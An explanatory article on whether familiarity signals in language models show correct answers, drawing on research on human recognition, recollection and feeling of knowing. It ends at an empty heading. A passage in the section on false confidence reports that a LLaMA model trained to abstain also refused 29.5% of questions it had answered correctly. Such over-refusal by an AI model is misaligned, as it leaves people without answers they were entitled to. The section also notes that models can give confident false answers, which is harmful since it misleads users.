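# Familiarity and Understanding in Language Models: Whether "Seen Before" Means "Can Answer"

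## What familiarity, recall and understanding mean for a language model

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. A model's internal numbers and output probabilities tend to differ between material that resembles its training text and material that does not. A familiarity signal is any measurable quantity that is higher for material that resembles the training text. Researchers have tried to use signals from inside models to catch false answers, so it matters whether those signals show that an answer is correct or only that the model has seen similar material before.

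The names "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" appear together very often in training text, because Obama worked there as a community organiser, taught law there and began his political career there. A model that has learned this association can use it to complete "Barack Obama taught law in the city of" with "Chicago", which is true. It can also use it to complete "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", which is false, because he was born in Honolulu. His name is equally familiar in both cases. The example is adapted from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). The paper's supposedly true sentence says that Obama studied in Chicago, which is an error of the kind the paper describes, since his universities were in Los Angeles, New York and Cambridge, Massachusetts.

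### Three questions about one answer

Familiarity means that the material, or something close to it, was in the model's training text. Recall means that the model can produce a particular stored fact, such as Honolulu for Obama's birthplace. Psychologists draw a related distinction in human memory, between sensing that one has met something before and retrieving the details. Understanding, in a testable sense, means staying correct when someone rewords the question or changes its conditions. Competence means answering a given question correctly and reliably, whether by recall or by working the answer out.

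A language model can register a name as familiar without being able to recall facts about the person. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (Brzezinka, 2026) studied a family of Polish models called Bielik, with 1.5 billion to 11 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Even in the smallest model, internal activity distinguished well-known athletes from unfamiliar names. Yet on questions about 42 of the well-known athletes, under strict grading, the smallest model got none right and the largest got 19.

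The simplest way to test for understanding is to reword the question. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) took 100 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for models, in six subjects, including high-school biology and professional law. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, wrote two new versions of each question. One put the same question in entirely different words. The other described the main people or things instead of naming them, as one might write "the president born in Honolulu" for Obama. Six models answered all three versions. If a model relies on familiar wording, its accuracy should fall on the new versions, even though they require the same knowledge.

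That reasoning works better for the paraphrases than for the descriptions. Someone who doesn't know where Obama was born can't work out who "the president born in Honolulu" is, however well they know his career, so a drop in accuracy on descriptions may come from one missing fact. Changing the conditions of a problem is a stricter test, because the correct answer can change too, making a memorised answer wrong.

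Philosophers usually require more for understanding than this. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, start from the view that to understand something is to grasp how its parts connect, and they look for those connections inside the model. At the lowest level of understanding, a model has one internal representation for the many ways of describing a thing. At the next level, it links representations into facts, and at the highest, it finds a principle that unites many facts. A behavioural test measures none of this, nor does it measure conscious experience. Blockhead, the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine that answers from a gigantic memorised table, would pass such a test if the table also covered the reworded questions.

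An exam covers a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, but examiners accept a pass as evidence of understanding because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) traces the problem with testing models this way to a mismatch between how people and models understand concepts. If a model can misunderstand haiku in a way no person would, it might define the form correctly each time the question is reworded, five times over, and still fail to write one. Passing such a test is therefore good evidence that a model can handle the kinds of changes tested, but weaker evidence that it can handle others.

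### Familiar or not, competent or not

Crossing familiarity with competence gives four cases.

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar material** | Obama taught law in Chicago | Obama was born in Chicago |
| **Unfamiliar material** | A newly invented arithmetic problem, worked out step by step | Brenda Johnston was born in Portland |

Brenda Johnston is another of Cheang and colleagues' examples. The model has learned nothing useful about the name, and the city it gives merely sounds plausible. A model in this position can abstain or, in the wording of *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), confabulate. A familiarity signal is useful in this case because an unknown name is a reason to expect a bad answer.

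A model can also correctly answer a problem it has not seen before. Suppose a factory packs 7 zorbels to a crate, fills 43 crates and then loses 12 zorbels. Zorbels are made up, so there is no stored fact about them to recall, but a model can apply the rules of arithmetic to get 43 × 7 − 12 = 289. Training experiments also suggest that models can go beyond recall. In a phenomenon called grokking, which Beckmann and Queloz describe, a network seems to only memorise its training examples for a long time, then abruptly starts getting unseen ones right. Its internal complexity typically falls as this happens, which suggests that something more compact has replaced the memorised examples.

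Research mathematics offers a much larger example. *OpenAI Publishes Internal Perplexity Data* (Yang, 2026), a news report in Chinese, relays OpenAI's account of a model that solved a series of long-open problems, including some that the company's researchers had thought about for years. The topics may well have been familiar to the model, since much is written about open problems, but it could not have recalled the solutions because the problems were still unsolved.

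Real cases are messier than the table. A name can be slightly familiar, and a model can be right six times in ten.

### From text to a prediction

A model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts each token into a list of numbers. At first, the list carries only general information about the token. The list then passes through a series of layers, and each layer adjusts it, partly by drawing on the lists for earlier tokens. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, the numbers for "bank" shift towards the riverside sense when "water", "mud" and "fish" are nearby. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

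Drawing on earlier work, Cheang and colleagues describe roughly how a model processes a prompt about Obama's birthplace. Early layers build up information about Obama at the tokens of his name, middle layers carry it to the last token of the prompt, and upper layers extract the attribute needed to predict the next word.

After the last layer, the model turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The model can then output the most likely word or, more commonly, draw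 one at random in proportion to the probabilities.

Training uses a penalty called the loss. For a single token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "all", the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is −ln 0.08, or about 2.53. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters to lower the average loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the same calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". He takes the probability of "chocolate" after "I really like", does the same for each other token to be predicted, and averages the negative logs.

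Perplexity puts that average back on a more readable scale:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

Here N is the number of tokens predicted and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th correct token. If a model gives three successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the average loss is about 1.39 and the perplexity is 4, roughly as if it had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1.

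Training lowers a model's loss on its training text, so low perplexity on a passage can be a signal of familiarity. The signal is imperfect because a bland sentence that nobody has written before can also have low perplexity, just because it is predictable, and so can a common falsehood.

Perplexity is also used to compare models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposes it as a shared measure for models from different developers, and Raschka finds it fascinating that it still correlates so well with perceived real-world performance, even though it measures prediction and not success at tasks. These comparisons between models don't show that any one model is right about the passages it predicts best.

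### Probes, features and steering

Researchers can compute perplexity from the model's output alone, but to look for familiarity in its hidden states, they often train a probe. They collect hidden states from many answers, label each answer correct or wrong, and fit a simple classifier to predict the label. The simplest probes use a weighted sum of the numbers in the hidden state. If the probe succeeds on answers it wasn't trained on, the hidden states contain information that correlates with the label.

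It is still unclear what these probes detect. If most of the correct answers concern famous people, a probe can do well by detecting fame. Cheang and colleagues argue that existing probes mainly detect whether a model is drawing on what it has learned about the subject. An associated hallucination, which is a false answer built on real associations (such as that Obama was born in Chicago), can therefore look much like a true answer.

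A feature is a direction in hidden states that responds to one recognisable concept. The further a hidden state lies along the direction, the more strongly the model represents the concept. The standard example, which Beckmann and Queloz discuss, is a feature that Anthropic researchers found in Claude 3 Sonnet. It responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, and it reached its strongest values only for that bridge, which suggests that it does not represent bridges or landmarks in general. Such features take some work to find because models seem to represent more of them in a layer than the layer has neurons. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that learns to rewrite each hidden state as a combination of a few directions from a very long list. Researchers still dispute how faithfully those directions match the features the model uses.

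Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's output. In the simplest version, the researcher replaces a hidden state *h* with *h* + α*v*, where *v* is the chosen direction and α sets the strength, and observes how the output changes. The Anthropic team used a similar method, holding the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum. Claude then answered a question about its physical form by saying that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. A probe could not have shown that the feature affects the output in this way. However, ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the result is weaker evidence about what the feature does in an ordinary conversation.

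### Scoring a signal with AUROC

Most studies of familiarity signals report their results as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For confidence scores, this is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one (Steyvers and Peters, 2025, *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*).

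Suppose a model answers six questions. Its three correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and its three wrong answers have 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Pairing each correct answer with each wrong one gives nine pairs. The correct answer at 0.9 has the higher score in all three of its pairs, and those at 0.7 and 0.4 each have the higher score in two. The AUROC is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher, here seven out of nine, or 0.78. A tie would count as half. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect score is 1.0. Steyvers and Peters report a similar AUROC, 0.778, for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions.

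AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Adding 0.1 to all six scores leaves it at 0.78, although average confidence rises from 55% to 65% while accuracy remains at 50%. Calibration, which is how well stated confidence matches accuracy, is a separate property, so a model can have a high AUROC and poor calibration, or the reverse.

An AUROC is also hard to interpret without knowing which two groups were compared. For Bielik, the familiarity signal separated famous names from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.95 to 1.00. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* notes that the same signal is much less informative about whether the answer will be correct. Even as a measure of familiarity, the score should be discounted somewhat. Obscure real names and invented names should both be unfamiliar, so a signal that tracked only familiarity should separate them with an AUROC near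 0.5. For Brzezinka, the AUROC was 0.70 to 0.82, which suggests that part of the signal may reflect how plausible a name looks, though some of the obscure names may have been faintly familiar.

### False confidence and needless doubt

Familiarity can produce false confidence when a model, or a person checking it, recognises the subject and takes this as a sign that the answer will be good. Psychologists use "feeling of knowing" for a judgement, made before any answer appears, that one can answer. Applied to a model, the term covers only the judgement and implies no experience. Models can be wrong with high confidence. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, cites work that found high-certainty hallucinations consistently across models and tasks.

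It can also produce needless doubt on new material. The zorbel problem looks strange but is easy to answer, and an overseer who distrusts everything strange will reject that answer. Training a model to refuse can cause a similar problem. Cheang and colleagues trained LLaMA-3-8B to decline questions it had answered falsely while making little use of what it had learned about the subject. In a test, it then refused 82% of such questions, but also 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly.

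An overseer who demands more familiarity before trusting an answer will catch more made-up answers about people like Brenda Johnston, but will also discard more correct answers to new problems. The false claim that Obama was born in Chicago would still get through, because few names are more familiar than his.

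## Familiarity and recollection in human memory

Psychologists were studying the difference between recognising something and knowing about it long before language models existed. In their standard example, which George Mandler described in 1980, someone sees their butcher on a bus (Balota, 2026, *Attention, memory and consciousness*). They are sure they recognise the face, but away from the shop they can't say whose it is. A moment later they may remember the counter and the apron, and realise who it is.

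When someone sees a man they have met before, the sense of having met him is familiarity, and retrieving details of the earlier meeting is recollection. Expecting to recall his name soon is a feeling of knowing. Dual-process theory holds that people can recognise something through either familiarity or recollection. *The Nature of Recollection and Familiarity* (Yonelinas, 2002) reviews thirty years of research on the theory.

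Familiarity comes in degrees and arrives quickly. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity, the signal associated with familiarity appears about 300 to 500 milliseconds after a person sees an item, and the signal associated with recollection appears at about 500 to 800 milliseconds (Cortes, Greve and colleagues, 2007, *Dynamics and robustness of familiarity memory*). People who have to answer very fast rely mainly on familiarity. Familiarity may be less automatic than many psychologists say. In short-term recognition tests, extracting familiarity needed the same limited mental capacity as classifying tones (Oberauer, 2018, *On the Automaticity of Familiarity in Short-term Recognition*).

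Familiarity also needs less storage than recall, since it takes one bit per item (seen or not seen), while recall has to bring back the whole item. In a simple simulated network of N neurons, Cortes and colleagues computed a single number for each pattern, its energy, which is lower by about N for a stored pattern than for a new one. Interference from M stored patterns makes the energy vary by about √(2M). This variation equals the energy difference when M = N²/2, which they take as the limit on how many patterns the network can recognise. A network of 1,000 neurons could therefore recognise about 500,000 patterns, whereas the number a network can recall grows only in proportion to N.

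People can't tell from familiarity alone where they met an item. Yonelinas (2001) explains that familiarity should help people distinguish studied items from new ones, but not two equally familiar items that they met in different places. The psychologist Larry Jacoby used this limitation to measure familiarity.

### Measuring the two processes

The simplest way to distinguish recollection from familiarity is to ask people. In the remember/know procedure, which Endel Tulving introduced in 1985, a participant who calls an item old then says "remember" if a specific detail of the earlier encounter came to mind, or "know" if the item only seems familiar. The procedure relies on people judging their own memories well.

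Jacoby's process-dissociation procedure (1991) relies on participants' performance instead. In the version that *Recognition memory in amnestic-mild cognitive impairment* describes, they study some words in red and others in green, then see them all in white, mixed with new words. The experimenter tells them to say "old" only to words they studied in green. Recollection and familiarity both favour the correct answer for a green word, but they conflict for a red one. Someone who recollects the red colour will say "new", while someone who only finds the word familiar may mistakenly say "old".

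Let R be the probability of recollecting a studied word's colour, and F the probability that the word is familiar enough to call old. A participant says "old" to a green word after recollecting it, or after failing to recollect it but finding it familiar. The rate of "old" answers in this inclusion condition is

I = R + F(1 − R)

A participant says "old" to a red word only when recollection fails and the word is familiar, so the rate in the exclusion condition is

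E = F(1 − R)

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives R = I − E. Dividing the second by 1 − R gives F = E/(1 − R). If participants say "old" to 80% of the green words and 30% of the red ones, then R = 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 and F = 0.30/0.50 = 0.60.

Multiplying F by 1 − R assumes that the two processes are independent, meaning that a word is just as likely to be familiar whether or not the person recollects it. *A meta-analysis of event-related potential correlates of recognition memory* lists two other possibilities, that recognition uses one process or the other but never both, or that everything people recollect is also familiar. The same data give very different estimates of familiarity depending on which assumption is used.

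| Assumption | I | E | R | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never both | R + F | F | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Independent | R + F(1 − R) | F(1 − R) | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Recollected items are always familiar | F | F − R | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The estimate of recollection is the same in every row, while the estimate of familiarity depends entirely on the assumption.

Tim Curran and Douglas Hintzman challenged the assumption that recollection (R) and familiarity (F) are independent. They found that estimates of R and F were correlated, and that longer study raised R but, oddly, lowered F. Jacoby and his colleagues replied that averaging over people or words can create such correlations. Jacoby also attributed the drop in F to the instructions, which may have led participants to produce the first word that came to mind and then check it. In support of the procedure, Balota cites a review of 20 studies in which manipulations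 such as divided attention changed R by 0.24 on average and F by only 0.002. This is what one would expect if the processes were independent, although it doesn't show that they are independent in every task.

### How Sebastian Weisdorf became famous

Familiarity can be real and still lead to a wrong conclusion. In *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989) had 64 students read a list of names aloud. Half of the names belonged to mildly famous people and half to people who were not famous, such as Sebastian Weisdorf. Half of the students also listened for runs of three odd digits while reading. The students then judged which names in a new, mixed list were famous.

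The students judged 13% or 14% of the new nonfamous names to be famous, compared with 25% of the nonfamous names they had read earlier. The listening task made almost no difference to this increase, but the students distracted by it recognised only 43% of the names they had read, compared with 65% for the others.

Remembering that a name was on the list couldn't help students judge whether it was famous in that experiment, since half of the listed names were. In a second experiment, which Balota describes, the list contained only nonfamous names, and the experimenters told the students so. Students who had read the list with full attention were now less likely to call a listed name famous than a new nonfamous one, because they could recollect where they had seen Weisdorf's name and dismiss it. Distracted students were still more likely to call the listed name famous, because it felt familiar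 and they didn't recollect where they had seen it.

Time can have the same effect as distraction. Lit Hub's *All Publicity is Good Publicity* recounts an experiment from the same year in which students who judged the names right after reading them knew that Weisdorf wasn't famous, but after a day's delay he seemed famous. The illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer, is a similar mistake.

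These experiments made the mistake fairly easy. Jacoby and colleagues chose famous people whose achievements most students couldn't name, and told the students they wouldn't have to say what anyone had done. That encouraged the students to judge by familiarity. The results are good evidence that people can mistake the source of familiarity, but weaker evidence of how often they do so when they have other information to judge by.

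### Could one process explain it all?

A simpler theory uses only one scale of memory strength. People say "remember" when an item's strength is above a high cut-off, "know" when it falls between that and a lower cut-off, and "new" when it is below both. In this theory, the butcher on the bus is just a weak memory. The theory would explain why people who say "know" can still identify an item's source more often than chance, a finding cited in *Examining the relationship between processing fluency and memory for source information*. They shouldn't be able to do this if "know" meant only familiarity.

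John Wixted, the best-known defender of the single scale, accepts that there are two processes. In *In Defense of the Signal Detection Interpretation of Remember/Know Judgments*, Wixted and Stretch (2004) argue that recollection and familiarity both contribute to each decision, and that their combined strength determines the answer. *Recollection Is a Continuous Process* challenges another claim of the standard theory, that recollection either happens or doesn't. Researchers still disagree about whether people base a given decision on one process or on the sum of both.

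Much of the argument has been about ROC curves, which plot correct recognitions against false alarms as people become more willing to say "old". AUROC is the area under this kind of curve. The curves haven't settled much, because a two-process model and a single-scale model both fit them accurately, as *Dual-process theory and signal-detection theory of recognition memory* (2007) acknowledges. *Forgetting tracked by recognition of pictures* goes further and calls the two models alternative formulations of the same data. More recently, *Memory's double take* found curves for working memory that standard single-component models can't fit. But the single-scale model it rules out produces only symmetrical curves, while the version at the centre of the older dispute can also produce asymmetrical ones, because it lets strength vary more for studied items than for new ones.

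Remember/know data seemed more decisive for a while. In 1990, John Gardiner and Rosalind Java reported that real words drew more "remember" answers than nonsense words, while nonsense words drew more "know" answers. That pattern is hard to explain if items differ only in their position on a single scale. *Revisiting the remember–know task* reports a failure to replicate it and notes that critics have found single-process explanations for much of the other behavioural evidence.

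The best evidence that familiarity and recollection are separate processes comes from patients with brain damage. *Unpacking the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Yonelinas, 2025) reports that patients with damage confined to the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, have trouble with recollection but keep normal familiarity. A patient known as NB lost familiarity but kept recollection after surgeons treating her epilepsy removed part of the neighbouring perirhinal cortex and left the hippocampus intact. If familiarity and recollection both depended on a single memory strength, damage that weakened it should have harmed both.

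Few patients have such selective damage, though later cases agree with NB's. The studies also measure recollection and familiarity with the disputed methods above, so some of the same doubts apply. Yonelinas himself warns against matching each process to a single brain region. Still, opposite losses in different patients are hard to explain with one scale, and on balance they favour two processes.

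### Recognition and recall in language models

Researchers have since given language models versions of these tests. In *Recognition, recall, and retention of few-shot memories in large language models*, Orhan (2023) further trained 19 models with up to 13 billion parameters on 600 sentences from blog posts too recent to have been in the models' earlier training data. To test recognition, Orhan paired each studied sentence with a new one and counted the studied sentence as recognised if the model's loss on it was lower. To test recall, Orhan gave the model the first half of a studied sentence and checked whether it produced the second half.

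After one exposure, almost all the models recognised studied sentences with very high accuracy, even when the alternative differed by a single synonym, such as "duty" for "obligation". None came close to perfect recall at that point, and most needed three exposures to reach it. Orhan then trained one model on unrelated news sentences. Its recall dropped steeply within about ten updates, while most of its recognition scores held up much better. With strings of random words, recall fell to chance even though the model still had a lower loss on studied strings than on unstudied ones. This is quite close to the butcher on the bus, because the model retains something of the earlier encounter but not enough to produce the content.

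Picking the more probable of two sentences requires much less information than reproducing one word for word, so a model with a single fading memory trace could pass the first test and fail the second. The gap between the two tests therefore isn't evidence that models have two memory processes. The comparison with people is also loose, because Orhan inferred recognition from the loss and never asked a model whether it had seen a sentence before. Loss also reflects more than memory for a particular item. After one exposure to strings of random words, models had a lower loss on those strings than on ordinary sentences, partly because the loss on ordinary sentences had gone up.

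Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained eight newer open models on invented facts, for example that a drug called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. They asked each model either to name the cure or to judge whether a proposed cure was right. The models consistently learned to judge answers before they learned to produce them. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their judgements got worse more slowly.

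Something similar happens with real facts in much larger models. When asked for the final scores of basketball games from around 2013, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 was right half the time. When Davidson and colleagues proposed a score, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. So a model can be useful for checking facts that it can't reliably supply. Part of the gap may again come from the task, since a yes-or-no question has far fewer possible wrong answers.

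Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, put lists of made-up objects and locations in GPT-4.1's prompt, then asked whether particular pairs had been on the list. Some objects and locations appeared in only one pair, others in as many as twenty. The model recognised at least 97% of the studied pairs whether the items had one partner or twenty. But when a listed object was paired with a listed location it had not appeared with, the rate of false "yes" answers rose from 16.9% for items with one partner to 52.5% for items with twenty. The object and the location were each familiar, but that familiarity alone can't show whether they had been paired.

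The last figure is a little doubtful. The paper describes 20 objects and 20 locations at each level, so giving every object twenty partners would use all 400 possible pairs and leave no new ones to test. The rise began at three partners, though, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the last figure alone. The lists were also in the prompt, so the experiment tests something closer to reading under interference than to memory from training.

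Even then, what the model learned in training can interfere. Chauvet (2024), in *Memory GAPS*, gave a small model, Mistral 7B, a list of 48 words early in a chat and later asked whether certain words were on it. The model answered yes for 46% of the words on the list and for 41% to 50% of the words not on it, depending on how those words were related to the list. When Chauvet asked for the words in order, one run produced a series of fruits that weren't on the list. Chauvet suggests that associations from training had overwhelmed the list. Mistral 7B is now old, and GPT-4.1's results suggest that larger models retain such lists much better.

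The human analogy is weakest for recollection. People who recollected seeing Weisdorf's name on the list could dismiss the name, but a language model normally has no record of the occasion on which it learned something. A model can name a source for a claim if its training text linked the two, or if the source is in its prompt or a search result. But naming a source from training means recalling another fact, which can go wrong in the same ways as recalling the claim itself.

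When Davidson and colleagues changed their invented facts and trained models further on the new answers, the models produced the new answer and almost never the old one, but they accepted both when asked to judge them. GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed the same weakness on the Billboard Hot 100, a weekly American music chart. They were worse at rejecting a song that had held the position in question a week earlier or later than at rejecting a random song from the top ten.

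Davidson and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which contained no statement that the old answer had become wrong. That is probably right, but people with the same kind of evidence can often remember which answer came second, as when someone learns a friend's new address without being told that the old one is out of date.

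## How people judge whether they know an answer

Someone who can't name the largest planet in the solar system may still feel sure they could pick it out from a list. J. T. Hart ran the first experiments on whether such feelings are accurate, and Nelson, Gerler and Narens (1984) use the planet question to explain the method. Participants first tried to recall the answers to general-knowledge questions. For each answer they couldn't recall, they judged whether they would recognise it. They then took a multiple-choice test on those questions, with options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Hart needed the multiple-choice test because someone who has never heard of Jupiter and someone who has the name on the tip of their tongue both score zero on recall.

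Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, reported two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. When people could not recall an answer, their feeling of whether they knew it predicted fairly well whether they would recognise it. Many later studies found the same, and Koriat (1993), in *How Do We Know That We Know?*, describes the usual result as better than chance but far from perfect.

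### Direct access or inference

Hart's explanation was that memory has a monitor, which can detect that an answer is stored even when the person can't retrieve it. Koriat compares this monitor to the directory on a computer disk, which lets one check whether a file exists without opening it. Such a monitor would keep people from searching for things they never learned and from relearning things they already know.

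The alternative is that people use other cues to infer whether they know the answer. Koriat (1995) gives two examples. Someone may reason that they know very little about South Africa, so they probably don't know the answer to a question about it. Someone who can't remember an acquaintance's name may remember the day they met, and conclude that they must know the name. Other inferences are quicker and involve no deliberate reasoning, as when a question feels familiar.

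Both explanations fit Hart's results, because people usually know more about familiar topics. They make different predictions when a question is familiar but the person doesn't know the answer, or the reverse. A monitor that detects stored answers should be unaffected by familiarity, whereas people who infer from familiarity should misjudge whether they know the answer. Signals inside language models could likewise track either stored answers or familiarity.

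Hart's method can't easily separate the two, and it may also change the feeling the experimenter wants to measure. Suppose an experimenter asks for the name of the principality between France and Spain. The experimenter usually moves on if the participant says "Andorra", but asks how likely they are to recognise the right answer if they say "Liechtenstein". As Koriat points out, the participant can tell from that question that their answer was wrong.

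### Retrieve or calculate?

In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?* (1992), Lynne Reder and Frank Ritter separated familiarity from knowledge using two-digit arithmetic problems such as 23 × 27, which few people know by heart. Some problems came up many times during the session, so participants gradually learned their answers.

In *To Calculate or Not to Calculate* (1997), participants had 850 milliseconds to choose, for each problem, between retrieving the answer from memory and calculating it. Schunn, Reder and colleagues set this limit to make people choose before they could find the answer. Participants then had 1.4 seconds to start answering if they chose to retrieve, or 20 seconds if they chose to calculate. Correct retrievals within the time limit earned by far the most points.

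People could usually retrieve the answer when they had chosen to, and usually couldn't when they had chosen to calculate, as direct access would predict. But Reder and Ritter had separately varied how often people saw each complete problem and how often they saw its parts, and exposure to the parts predicted the choice better than knowledge of the answer did.

The clearest evidence came from problems that kept the numbers but changed the operation. In *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*, Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) give the example of someone who has practised 25 + 39, which is 64, and then sees 25 × 39, which is 975. Participants were as likely to choose to retrieve an answer from memory for problems like the second as for the originals, even though they hadn't learned the new answers. If they had been detecting stored answers, they would have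 chosen retrieval less often for the new problems. The numbers were equally familiar in both, so the result suggests that people were judging by the numbers in the question.

Alternatively, a participant who saw 25 × 39 might have mistaken it for 25 + 39 and begun to retrieve 64. The feeling of knowing would then come from partly retrieving an answer, though the wrong one.

To test this, Schunn and colleagues made some problems familiar while giving people few chances to learn their answers. Each time one of these problems appeared, participants chose between retrieving and calculating as usual, but five times out of seven the screen then went blank and they moved on. Half of all the problems were multiplications. The other half used an invented operation called sharp, in which the sum of the tens digits is multiplied by the sum of the units digits and then by three, and only the last two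 digits are kept. For example, 52 # 34 is 44, because (5 + 3) × (2 + 4) × 3 = 144.

Merely seeing a problem made the 20 participants whose data the researchers analysed more likely to choose retrieval, which should not have happened if they relied on a glimpse of some answer. Among problems they rarely got to answer, they chose retrieval more often for those they had seen more often. After allowing for how often they had seen a problem, they chose retrieval slightly less often if they had been given more chances to answer it. Their answer speed, by contrast, depended on how often they had answered the problem, and the number of times they had merely judged it had no further effect.

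Schunn and colleagues also found that people chose retrieval equally often for ordinary and rarely answered problems when total exposure time was equal. This comparison is weaker because exposure time included time spent studying the answer, but the experiment still makes the early-glimpse explanation hard to defend.

It may seem odd that people would judge whether they can retrieve an answer when they could simply try. Schunn and colleagues suggest how such a judgement could work, using a model of memory as a network. There is a node for each number, each operation, each complete problem and each answer. A node grows stronger each time a person meets what it represents, and the effect of each encounter fades with time:

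B = c × Σ tᵢ⁻ᵈ

Here B is the node's lasting strength, tᵢ is the time since the i-th encounter, and c and d are constants. If c is 1 and d is 0.5, encounters 1, 4 and 16 minutes ago contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25, for a total strength of 1.75.

In this network, when a problem appears, its numbers and operation activate the problem nodes they are linked to. The numbers in 25 × 39 therefore activate the node for 25 + 39, and matching two of the three parts may be enough for the person to choose retrieval. Activation reaches the problem node before the answer, so a person can use the problem node to judge whether they know the answer before they retrieve it.

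Recordings of brain activity also indicate that the judgement starts early. Paynter, Reder and Kieffaber (2009), in *Knowing we know before we know*, repeated the arithmetic task while recording electrical activity from the scalp. Activity on trials where people successfully retrieved an answer differed from activity on calculation trials 180 to 280 milliseconds after the problem appeared, which is earlier than the usual signal of familiarity. Paynter and colleagues suggest that this difference reflects how easily people process a problem they have seen before. But the main comparison had only 19 participants, and the timing alone can't show what the signal represents.

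### Strengthening the cue or the answer

Arithmetic is unusual because people can calculate an answer they don't remember. Schwartz and Metcalfe instead used pairs of words in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments* (1992). The first word in each pair was the cue, and the second was the target that people later had to recall.

In the first two experiments, participants either read the target or generated it themselves, and generating a word tends to make it easier to remember. Participants had also rated half of the cues for pleasantness, which made those cues more familiar without teaching anything about their targets. The two manipulations had opposite effects.

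| What the experimenters changed | Recall of the target | Feeling of knowing |
|---|---|---|
| Participants generated the target | Increased | No change |
| Participants had already rated the cue | No change | Increased |

A more familiar cue strengthened people's feeling that they knew the answer, even though it didn't help them recall anything. A stronger memory of the answer didn't strengthen the feeling, as it should have if people had direct access to that memory.

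The third experiment was less clear. It used general-knowledge questions, and the extra exposure to the cue or the target came after people had first tried to answer. Both kinds of exposure increased the feeling of knowing. Schwartz and Metcalfe then ran a fourth experiment to correct difficulties with the third. Koriat and Levy-Sadot conclude from the work as a whole that exposure to the cue increased the feeling of knowing, while exposure to the target generally did not. The third experiment leaves open the possibility that the target sometimes contributes.

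Metcalfe, Schwartz and Joaquim found similar results in 1993 by having people learn two lists of word pairs. A participant might learn "table–river" from the first list and "table–candle" from the second. When people couldn't recall a target from the second list, they had a stronger feeling of knowing it if its cue had also been on the first list. Repeating the targets had no such effect. A repeated cue is a poor reason for confidence here, because the old partner can interfere with memory for the new one.

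Koriat and Levy-Sadot note that in one of the 1993 experiments, making the cue more familiar also led people to give more answers, both right and wrong. The feeling of knowing might therefore have come from what the cue brought to mind rather than from its familiarity.

### Whatever comes to mind

According to Koriat's accessibility account, people who search for an answer and fail still come up with fragments, such as a first letter, a related name or a memory of where they read about the subject. The more fragments they find, and the more easily they find them, the more strongly they feel that they know the answer. They can't tell directly which fragments are right, so wrong ones strengthen the feeling too.

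In one experiment, people studied a nonsense string of letters, recalled as many letters as they could, and judged how likely they were to recognise the whole string among similar ones. Their confidence rose with the number of letters they recalled, whether those letters were correct or incorrect. When the number of letters was the same, people were more confident if the letters had come to mind faster.

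Koriat measured accuracy with gamma, a correlation that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing. Like AUROC, it compares pairs of items, but it leaves out ties. The average gamma between people's judgements and their later recognition was .55. So when a person gave different judgements to a string they later recognised and one they didn't, the recognised string had the higher judgement about 78% of the time. The number of letters recalled, right or wrong, predicted recognition at least as well, with a gamma of .58.

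People could predict fairly well whether they would recognize a string of letters, even without any access to the stored string. Suppose someone recalls three letters of one string and one letter of another. They may not know which letters are right, but if most of the letters people recall are right, they probably remember the first string better. Judging by the number of letters recalled works because memory is usually accurate, and it should fail when memory is misleading.

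A definition can also make people feel that they know a word without helping them recall it. Koriat and Lieblich (1977) gave 56 people 62 definitions and asked for the words. How well a definition brought the right word to mind was distinct from how well it created an initial feeling of knowing. Definitions with redundant information tended to produce too strong a feeling, probably because the extra details brought up more associations without helping people find the word. Words with many near neighbours had a similar effect.

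### Combining familiarity and accessibility

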